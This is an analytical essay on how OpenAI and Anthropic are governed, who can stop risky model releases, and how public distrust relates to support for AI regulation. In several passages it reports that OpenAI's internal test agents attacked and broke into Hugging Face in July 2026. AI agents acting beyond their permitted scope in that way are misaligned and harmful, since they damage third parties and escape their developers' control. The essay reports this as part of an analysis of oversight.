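OpenAI's commercial business used to be a limited liability company that capped investors' profits. In late October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, and Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the Foundation's stake at $130 billion. Its value had risen to nearly $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring.

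The Foundation owns 26% of the company, but its control does not depend on the size of that stake. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities and their assets. In return for not objecting they obtained 20 commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most important ones for safety:

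- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
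- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see the information its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only the Foundation.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any material weakening of its Class N rights.

The two sides agreed to settle disputes in San Francisco's Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. These commitments would therefore be harder for OpenAI to drop than its 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research. But the agreement does not define "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published the contract with the committee, so outsiders do not know exactly which decisions need the committee's approval.

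Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor who studies nonprofits, similarly told Stokel-Walker in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business.

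### Who decides whether to release a risky model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, sets out most of the process. The agreement with California adds the last step.

1. Staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
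3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on the planned safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
5. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, demand information and stop the release.

The advisory group is a weak check on the chief executive. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also make decisions without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. The committee is the only body in the process that does not answer to Altman. He was a member until September 2024, when the committee also gained the power to delay launches, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024).

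It is unclear whether OpenAI must wait for the committee to approve a release or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The April 2025 framework allows the board to "reverse a decision", which suggests that the decision comes first, but the agreement's "approval right" suggests that OpenAI has to wait. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave evidence in Musk's lawsuit that it does wait. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

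His sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But the public does not know when the delays happened or what worried the committee. If nobody resisted the delays, the committee has not yet overruled managers who were determined to release.

The committee also depends on managers for much of its information. The directors in 2023 also had the power to act, but Toner complained that Altman gave them inaccurate information about safety processes. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a panel of four. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone at the Foundation oversees the company full-time.

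The events of summer 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI had expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached "Critical", the framework's highest danger level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework in August, when its Astra model was close to that level in cyberattack skills. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as its first Critical model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes many new protections, including monitoring that uses a lot of computing power, but does not mention who approved the release.

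The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing, but the committee could have intervened, because its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee at the time. The committee later oversaw the company's investigation.

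### Two boards with nearly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. This overlap weakens the Foundation's strongest power, which is to replace the company's directors. A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so to replace the company's whole board, the two directors who serve only the Foundation would need votes from four of the nine people they were trying to replace.

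Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter later testified about delays, which partly answers Weissman's objection. Aprill worries about motive. She told Stokel-Walker that when most of the Foundation's directors also run the company, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics more reason to worry when he testified in the same trial as Kolter, describing the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

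OpenAI has responded partly by appointing independent people. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems follow human intentions, then founded a nonprofit on the subject and later evaluated AI models for the US government. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. While he keeps his government job, he will stay out of any work there that involves OpenAI or model testing.

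Christiano has one vote in eleven, and he was appointed seven weeks after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. His appointment also did little to change the balance of the committee. If its other members have stayed since late 2025, three of the five still sit on the company's board. But the appointment is a somewhat credible sign that the company intends to listen to safety advice, because a company planning to ignore it would be taking a risk by appointing a well-known safety researcher who might resign in protest.

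Shared directors have the advantage of knowing the business. A wholly separate Foundation board would depend even more on what managers chose to tell it. To address divided loyalties, the agreement requires shared directors to take yearly training on their duties to each board, though the company's chief compliance officer helps give it. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. In July 2026 the two boards added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both companies are OpenAI customers.

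### Checking the OpenAI Report Card

*OpenAI Report Card* grades the company on its first year under the agreement. It is a campaign document, and the people behind it had already complained to Bonta in May 2026 about the board structure. Some of its claims are accurate, but others go beyond what the agreement says.

| Claim in the *Report Card* | How it compares with the agreement and other evidence |
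|---|---|
| The Foundation did the bare minimum on separate directors, at the last minute | The number is right. The agreement required one besides Kolter, and OpenAI appointed one. It did so about seven weeks before the deadline. |
| The Foundation must properly staff its safety committee | No clause requires this. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. |
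| OpenAI must put its mission ahead of profit | This is true of the Foundation's directors. The agreement imposes it on the company's directors only for safety and security. |
| OpenAI dropped "safety" from its mission | The agreement does not require the word. It preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change since the restructuring. |
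| OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack | The agreement does not mention the team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July, but OpenAI says it still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. |

The staffing clause reflects worse on the Foundation than the *Report Card*'s version of it does, because the Foundation's board has the final say if the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs. So if the committee has no staff of its own, the Foundation could demand some, and it may not have done so.

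The *Report Card* does not raise another possible objection, which concerns the wording of California's text. It requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter to serve only the Foundation. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, who would have had to leave the company's board. Christiano was new, so he would not qualify under that reading. But Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and even the *Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

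### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its official purpose is to build advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In 2023 the company gave a special class of shares, Class T, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust's power to elect and remove directors grew in stages and now covers four of the seven.

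Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1*, 2026), and trading began on 19 November. The company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Founder LLC, whose members are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six others, owns a single Class F share. Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that this share gives the seven members 50.1% of the votes.

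New investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, who can fill the three board seats that the trust does not control. Nobody else can stop the founders and the trustees if they agree, and the trust's directors have a majority of one if they disagree.

This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster profits, but everyone else has to rely on the judgment of about a dozen people. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that choosing the trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped to choose the initial trustees, which could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trust now appoints its own members, and recently chose Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who has his own reputation to protect.

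Anthropic's board majority is more independent than OpenAI's, but its rules are less clear about who can stop a dangerous release. OpenAI has a committee with written power to do so. Frazier had seen no explicit rule at Anthropic that such a decision must go to the board. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who handle a release badly, but that may be too late.

### A board that wants a new chief executive

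Suppose a majority of directors at each company votes to dismiss the chief executive while staff and investors object, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. The table assumes that a simple majority is enough.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | Five of nine company directors | Four of seven directors |
| Who appointed them | The Foundation | The trust appoints four, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
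| Whether investors can replace them | They cannot appoint directors | They cannot outvote the founders, who cannot remove the trust's four |
| Who could force a reversal | The Foundation's board | The trustees |
| What the chief executive keeps | No direct stake in the company | A share in the founders' voting majority |

The dismissal would be lawful at both companies, and investors could not vote to undo it. At OpenAI, however, the agreement gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint company directors but does not use that word for the power to remove them, so shareholders might have some right to remove directors too. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

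OpenAI's directors would also have a new legal argument for refusing to reinstate a chief executive they had dismissed over safety, because they would have to disregard shareholders' financial losses from that decision. But they might not have been able to use this argument in 2023, because their complaint was about candour and the company's lawyers found that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal. It is unclear whether misleading the board about a safety review would count as a safety issue. And if most of the staff were about to leave, the directors could reasonably conclude that the company's mission required them to reinstate him.

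The Foundation could not give much independent support either, because nine of its eleven directors would be the same people already under pressure. Anthropic's trustees would be a separate group, and a falling share price would cost them nothing. But if they gave in, they could replace the four directors with people who would reinstate the chief executive.

A dismissed Anthropic chief executive would also keep more power than Altman had. Amodei and the six others would still have most of the votes on shareholder matters, and the new chief executive would have to work with them and up to three directors they had elected.

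Neither structure would stop staff from threatening to leave en masse for a well-funded rival, which is how OpenAI's directors were defeated. OpenAI's staff also own part of the company, so they have financial reasons to resist. The directors' best defence might be to persuade staff that a dismissal was justified, but OpenAI's agreement with California does not require them to give reasons. Anthropic, as a listed company, would have to announce a dismissal within four business days but would not have to explain it. Another unexplained dismissal could therefore end the same way, even if every director used their powers correctly.

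### Whether a company can govern itself

In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had joined OpenAI's board hopeful about its structure. They argued that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, which had a charitable mission and a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss the chief executive. When the directors used that power, the people with money at stake won. Toner and McCauley therefore argued that governments had to regulate AI companies, but warned that badly designed rules could burden smaller ones.

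In reply, Taylor and Summers disputed the account of what had happened at OpenAI, citing the WilmerHale review and their own good experience working with Altman.

These replies are relevant to whether Altman deserved to be dismissed, but they do less to answer the argument about profit. Even if the directors were wrong about him, staff and investors overturned a decision that OpenAI's rules gave to the board, and they did so before anyone had investigated who was right. Losing to financial pressure shows the same weakness in the board whether or not its decision was correct.

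Toner and McCauley's argument rests on only one case, in which the directors acted in haste, gave no evidence and warned nobody. A better-prepared board might have won. Companies also sometimes accept losses on principle. Anthropic lost its federal business early in 2026 rather than allow certain military and surveillance uses, and Kolter says nobody at OpenAI resisted the committee's delays. But neither case involved a board removing a popular leader, which is a much harder test.

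OpenAI now mixes self-governance with outside control. Its directors make the decisions, but state officials negotiated the rules and can go to court if the company breaks them. The firmest limits on profit, such as the rule that directors must ignore shareholders on safety, are now promises to the attorneys general. The need for outside officials to secure these limits partly proves Toner and McCauley right.

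### Which organisations Americans would trust

A government could go further and put a different kind of organisation in charge of powerful AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Of these, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at six or more out of ten, and 48% gave it a ten.

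The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above".

"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among people who chose one of the six options, more than half picked a public-private or multinational partnership. The US government and private firms each had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those people may have firmly believed that none of the options deserved trust.

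People who cared more about monitoring were less drawn to private firms. Based on the researchers' published estimates, each extra point people gave monitoring on a ten-point scale was associated with about 36% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over private firms, after adjusting for age, sex, income and views on competition with China. Someone who rated monitoring at ten would have about 4.6 times the odds of someone who rated it at five. The people a safety reform is most meant to reassure may therefore be among the hardest to win over while a private company stays in charge.

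The survey did not include a company controlled by a charity, like OpenAI, or one with a board majority chosen by independent trustees, like Anthropic. It also did not describe how any of the organisations would work, so respondents were probably reacting to the names. Many may like the sound of a partnership but disagree about who should be in it.

OpenAI has proposed giving the federal government a 5% stake in each of several AI companies, according to Not For Private Gain. That stake would not give the government control, so the proposal is not much like the partnerships in the survey. In Russia, state ownership coincided with a recovery of trust in banking, but the state owned the bank that savers trusted.

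### Whether a new structure has moved public trust

None of the surveys or experiments described so far shows that changing who controls an AI developer raised public trust in it. Sargent and colleagues asked about preferences at one point in time and did not measure trust in any company before and after a change in control.

The timing of the opinion polls also makes it hard to tell whether a change of control restores trust. OpenAI restructured between Morning Consult's polls of April 2025 and April 2026, and its net trust slipped over that year. Meta AI's net trust fell more than twice as much without a comparable change in control. The restructuring may have softened OpenAI's fall or made no difference. Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November, so even a quick poll would have had little time to record a reaction.

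Changing who controls a company may do little to restore trust. OpenAI accepted its new rules while two attorneys general were deciding whether to object, and in Nakayachi and Watabe's experiments people gave little credit for monitoring that someone else had imposed. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust voluntarily, but before any crisis of its own, so there was no lost public trust to repair.

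Most people also know very little about these arrangements. Most Americans had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, so few can have known that a trust appoints most of its directors. Even someone who studied both structures would still have to decide whether to trust Kolter and his committee, or Anthropic's trustees, instead of the chief executives. The committee members and trustees have spent much less time in public view than Altman, and they do most of their work for the companies in private.

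## Does lost trust make people want more regulation?

People who stop trusting a company can stop buying from it, but that gives them little protection from an AI developer whose systems also affect non-users. They may ask the government to control the developer instead. If distrust regularly has this effect, an AI company that loses public trust in a governance crisis should also face stricter laws, and regaining trust should ease the pressure for such laws.

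### Why distrust might create demand for regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) examines why people who think their government is corrupt often want more government. In its model, everyone grows up either civic or uncivic and can then start a business. The business is worth between 0 and 1 to its owner, with every value equally likely. A civic owner harms nobody. An uncivic owner pollutes, cheats or sells dangerous goods, and does society harm *e*, which is greater than the value of any business. Nobody can tell the two kinds of owner apart, so people vote either to let everyone open a business or to require a permit.

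Permits work badly because the officials come from the same population as the owners. Civic officials fear the harm and refuse everyone. Uncivic officials sell permits for a bribe of 0.5. Civic owners won't pay it, and only the more valuable half of the uncivic owners' businesses are worth the bribe. If *u* is the uncivic share of the population, the average benefit to society, after subtracting the harm, is roughly:

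No permits: 0.5 − u × e

Permits: (u² ÷ 2) × (0.75 − e)

The 0.5 is the average value of a business. The u² appears because a business opens under the permit system only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official. The 0.75 is the average value of the businesses that are worth the bribe. If *e* is 1.5, the results are:

| Uncivic share of the population | No permits | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.02 |
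| 60% | −0.40 | −0.14 |

With these numbers, permits do more harm than good until the share of uncivic people passes about 37%. Above that share, people are better off with permits, even though every business that opens belongs to someone who paid a bribe. When most people are uncivic, the corrupt permit system still prevents about two thirds of the loss. People can therefore despise the regulator and still want it to have more power, because they think unregulated business would be worse.

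In this model, an AI developer that hid a failed safety test would be an uncivic owner. Citizens who suspected many developers of this would want rules for all of them, whatever they thought of the officials in charge.

Regulation also rewards bribery in the model, so over time more people become uncivic and trust falls further. Because distrust and regulation increase each other, a correlation between them cannot show which came first.

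### The evidence from countries and individuals

Aghion and colleagues measured distrust by the share of people in each country who said one can't be too careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of legal steps needed to open a business in 1999. Across 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in regulation. Distrust of companies gave a similar result. Among countries with similar incomes, education and population, those where the share of people with no confidence at all in major companies was 10 percentage points higher required about 16% more steps.

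The correlation did not hold among poor countries. The researchers also knew of no good way to separate cause from effect, because most things that might change a country's trust, such as its colonial history, might also change its laws directly. They described their evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not as proof.

Within the same country, people with no confidence in major companies favored government responsibility for people's welfare only 0.2 points more on a ten-point scale. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about eight percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy can be preferable to a market.

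These surveys measured lasting attitudes, whereas a company in a governance crisis can lose trust within days. The closest thing to a sudden change in the data was the fall of communism. Between 1990 and 2000, hostility to competition rose by half a point more on a ten-point scale in formerly communist countries than in the richer democracies. Distrust of companies also rose more, but the difference could be due to chance. So people wanted more state control during an upheaval, but the researchers could not link this to a loss of trust in business. Almost everything else in those countries was changing too.

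### Seven countries in December 2025

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied this question for AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". The average answer was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. Every country's average was above the midpoint, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

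The researchers then looked for characteristics associated with stronger support. The table shows how much support differed between groups after adjusting for the other measured characteristics.

| Comparison | Difference in support (seven-point scale) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 | +0.52 to +0.80 |
| Sees AI as a risk, compared with an opportunity | +0.63 | +0.49 to +0.78 |
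| Aged 65 or over, compared with 18 to 34 | +0.60 | +0.45 to +0.76 |
| High trust in technology firms, compared with low | +0.13 | −0.02 to +0.29 |
| High trust in government, compared with low | +0.12 | −0.03 to +0.28 |

People with high trust in technology firms supported regulation slightly more than others did, though the difference could be chance. If distrust of companies created demand for regulation, they should have supported it less, and the range of plausible effects almost rules out even a tiny effect in that direction. Sorting people into supporters and non-supporters, instead of using the full scale, again gave a positive link, and this one was unlikely to be chance.

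Lundgren and Tallberg's result warrants caution because they had not planned this analysis before collecting the data, and they asked about technology companies in general, not AI developers. Careless answers may also have distorted the result. About four in ten respondents failed a demanding check on whether they had read a question properly. Because 7 was the most positive answer on both the trust and regulation scales, anyone who clicked 7 each time without reading would have appeared to trust companies and support regulation.

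### Whether support was already at its ceiling

Support for regulation in this study was probably not so high that it hid an effect of distrust. The average was 1.7 points below the maximum, and answers varied a good deal. Age, education and perceived risk each shifted support by about 0.6 points, so an effect of distrust could have shown up too.

Support for regulation was much closer to universal in Germany, where 90% of 1,506 people in a June 2023 telephone survey said there should be legal requirements for AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the survey using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each answer to the other answers that best predict it. One chain of arrows ran from fear that AI will become uncontrollable, through the view that the EU's planned rules were not strict enough, to support for legal requirements.

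Among people who strongly agreed that they feared losing control of AI, 48% thought the EU rules too weak, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But opinions of the rules could make little difference to overall support, which was 93% among people who thought them too weak, 92% among those who thought them about right, and 73% among the few who thought them too strict. Combining these figures gives estimated support of about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least.

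The German survey did not ask about trust in companies, so it cannot show whether distrust matters. But it does show that a factor can strongly affect whether people think the rules are strict enough while barely affecting whether they want any rules. The wording of Lundgren and Tallberg's survey could hide such an effect, because someone who would accept a light disclosure law and someone who would shut down the industry can both strongly agree that AI requires regulation.

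### Whether perceived risk hides the effect

Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who saw AI as equally risky, which could hide an effect of distrust. Suppose a woman learns that an AI company's executives misled its directors about safety checks. She trusts the company less, so she expects more accidents and therefore wants stricter laws. Comparing her with people who expect just as many accidents misses this effect, because her distrust changed her view of the laws by making her expect more accidents.

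Bullock and colleagues ran the analysis both ways on their 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They asked about two stronger measures, slowing AI development and banning some advanced kinds of AI. The table shows how many standard deviations support changed for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI companies.

| Measure | Ignoring perceived risk | Among people who see the same risk |
|---|---|---|
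| Slow AI development | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Ban some advanced AI | −0.11 | +0.05 (could be chance) |

Controlling for perceived risk removed about half of the link between distrust and wanting a slowdown, and all of the link between distrust and wanting bans.

The larger figures are better estimates if distrust makes people fear AI, and the smaller ones are better if fear of AI makes people distrust its developers. Bullock and colleagues interviewed each person once, so they cannot tell whether the distrust or the fear came first. Their measure of trust also included a question about whether developers can control all versions of an AI, which is close to asking how risky AI is.

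Even if distrust increases support for regulation by making people more afraid of AI, the total effect in Lundgren and Tallberg's data is unlikely to be large. Suppose that people with high trust in technology firms were 30 percentage points less likely to see AI as a risk. Their lower fear would reduce their support for regulation by 0.30 × 0.63, or about 0.19 points. Adding the direct difference of +0.13 gives a total effect of −0.06 on a seven-point scale. For the total to reach even −0.3, the gap in perceived risk would have to be nearly 70 percentage points.

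### How strict, and who writes the rules

The two studies conflict less than they first seem to, because their survey questions differed. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing and banning AI, and found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of either. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI requires regulation. Many people who trust AI companies probably think some regulation is reasonable but a ban is not.

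Anthropic's survey supports the same conclusion. The heaviest users of AI, who trusted AI companies more than other people did, were much less likely to say that AI development should slow down or stop. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the whole population.

Trust in companies may also affect whom people want to write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose safety over innovation by about 12 percentage points, and government over technology firms by about three. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government, but still leaned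 slightly towards it.

Distrust of AI companies may therefore affect the content of regulation more than the demand for it. A company that regained public trust might face less pressure to pause development and have more say in drafting rules, even if the public still wanted it regulated.

### What could show cause and effect

No published study appears to have measured the same people's support for regulation before and after they lost trust in an AI company, or to have lowered that trust experimentally and measured the effect on support. The closest experimental evidence concerns fear. Bullock and colleagues cite Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that framing AI automation in terms of lost jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

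Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where public preferences have proved very sensitive to perceived risk and prominent accidents. If AI is similar, a crisis that makes the technology look dangerous is more likely to increase demand for regulation than one that only raises doubts about a company's leaders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people learned that a developer could lose control of its systems. OpenAI's 2023 board dispute raised doubts about its chief executive's honesty, but the public was not told of any danger. Evidence that an executive lied about safety could raise doubts about honesty and also make AI look more dangerous.

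Most respondents to an AIPI poll taken after the 2023 dispute thought it had increased the need to regulate AI. The poll does not show whether lost trust makes people want more regulation, because people who already wanted regulation can easily say yes to such a question.

An experiment could separate the effect of lost trust from that of perceived risk. One group would read about executives deceiving their directors about money, a second would read about a dangerous accident at an honest company, and a third would read neither. Researchers would then measure trust, perceived risk and support for specific laws to see whether dishonesty alone changes that support.

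### Why 15% and 71% cannot settle it

In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, and 71% said the government should be involved in its development and regulation. These percentages alone don't show whether people want regulation because they distrust the companies, since they don't show how each person answered both questions.

Let T be the share of people who trust AI companies and want government involved, as a percentage of those who trust them. Let N be the equivalent share among everyone else. The two published figures require only that:

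0.15 × T + 0.85 × N = 71%

Many pairs of numbers fit.

| If support among those who trust AI companies is | Support among everyone else must be | Distrust would appear to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | increase support greatly |
| 71% | 71% | make no difference |
| 100% | 66% | reduce support |

Based on the survey, support among people who do not trust the companies is between 66% and 84%, while support among those who do could be anything from 0% to 100%. The 85% counted as not trusting the companies also includes people who skipped the question or had no opinion. Anthropic could narrow these ranges by publishing a table that breaks down answers to the second question by answers to the first.

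The same arithmetic is more informative about trust in government. Of the respondents, 71% wanted the government involved in AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. At least 51% of Americans therefore want the government involved without saying that they trust the federal government to make those decisions. Some may prefer their state or local government, which 19% trusted, but that still leaves at least 32% who want government involved and trust neither. These people fit the puzzle that Aghion and colleagues set out to explain.

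### Distrust of government as a brake

Many people distrust both AI companies and the officials who would regulate them. Bullock and colleagues found that, after accounting for trust in AI companies and AI technology, people with more trust in government showed more support for slowing AI (0.23 standard deviations per standard deviation of trust) and for bans (0.20). Doubts about government therefore seem to discourage some people from supporting strong measures. But two of the three questions used to measure trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the result may mostly mean that people favour rules they think would work.

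The pattern is quite different without those adjustments. On the one question directly about trust in governments, people who trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI down. They also tended to trust companies, and people who trust everyone see less need for restrictions. The same overlap between kinds of trust probably affected the surveys by Aghion and colleagues, in which distrust of civil servants made no detectable difference to whether people wanted the government to take more responsibility. General distrust may have made people want more state control, while distrust of officials made them want less.

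Comparing countries gives little sign that distrust of government reduces demand for AI regulation. Stanford HAI reports a 2025 Ipsos survey that asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Six of those countries also appear in Lundgren and Tallberg's study.

| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) |
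|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 5.54 |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 |
| India | 65% | 4.77 |

Support for regulation was strongest in the countries where people trusted their own governments least. Aghion and colleagues' theory would predict this, but the comparison covers only six countries, and differences in wealth could explain it too. India and South Africa are much poorer than Britain and the United States, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with higher incomes supported regulation more.

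Americans' distrust of government may show up more in what they expect from it. In another 2025 survey that Stanford HAI describes, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and the rest were unsure. In all 50 states, more people expected too little regulation than too much. Answers differed little by party but more by age, with 51% of people aged 65 and over expecting too little.

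The 41% is much lower than the 71% who wanted government involved, partly because respondents were making a forecast. Someone who wants very strict laws might say that regulation will not go far enough, but so might someone who wants modest laws and expects Congress to do nothing. Likewise, the 27% may include both AI enthusiasts and people who fear what the government would do with more power.

### The November 2026 elections

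Distrust affects lawmakers more if people vote on it. In October 2026, Johnson wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters do not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. Democrats won control of Congress two weeks later, but it is far from clear that AI had much to do with the result.

Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reported findings from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal. AI came last, at 1%, when his firm asked people after the election what had driven their vote. But when it asked which industries the Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters apparently wanted AI companies restrained but chose their candidates for other reasons.

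Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gave AI a larger role, reporting that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Both accounts can be right, because a small group can decide a close race. If 1% of voters cared most about AI, and all backed one candidate instead of splitting evenly, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point, which is enough to swing a few contests but not to explain a national result.

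Voters were much clearer about data centres near their homes. Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Mills, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that big majorities opposed building data centres in their own community. The ballot results overstate national opposition somewhat, because places that hold such votes are likely to have strong opposition already. They are also weak evidence about trust in AI developers, since people may object to a data centre's noise or its effect on their electricity bills however much they trust its owner.

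Two other speakers at the event Mills covered came closer to explaining the mood. Andrew Mamo, who had advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, linked their frustration to long-standing distrust of big technology companies, especially social media platforms. If he is right, some of the distrust AI companies now face began before most people had heard of them, and an AI company could not remove it by reforming its own board.

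Lawmakers may still act on public demand for AI regulation, even though it decides few votes. Transformer's analysis *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

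## Should people trust AI developers more than they do?

Few people trust AI companies, but this is a problem only if the companies deserve more trust than they get. Most discussion treats it as a problem for the companies to fix. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people who talk about rebuilding trust tend to skip the question of whether it is deserved.

### Well-placed trust

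In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls more trust "a stupid aim". She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. She also objects to the word "rebuild", because trust is given by other people. A company can only behave well and give people usable evidence that it does.

O'Neill thinks that judging trustworthiness means asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. She might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She thinks that if a pollster asked whether you trusted fishmongers, you would sensibly reply "To do what?" Similarly, someone might trust OpenAI to tidy up a spreadsheet but not to decide whether its next model is safe to release, and a single answer about trust in "AI companies" has to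 cover both.

A product's popularity is poor evidence too. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill mocked the idea that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. She also explained why trustworthiness is much harder to measure than trust. Pollsters can ask people whom they trust, but untrustworthy people hide what they are, because a lie that everyone can detect does not work.

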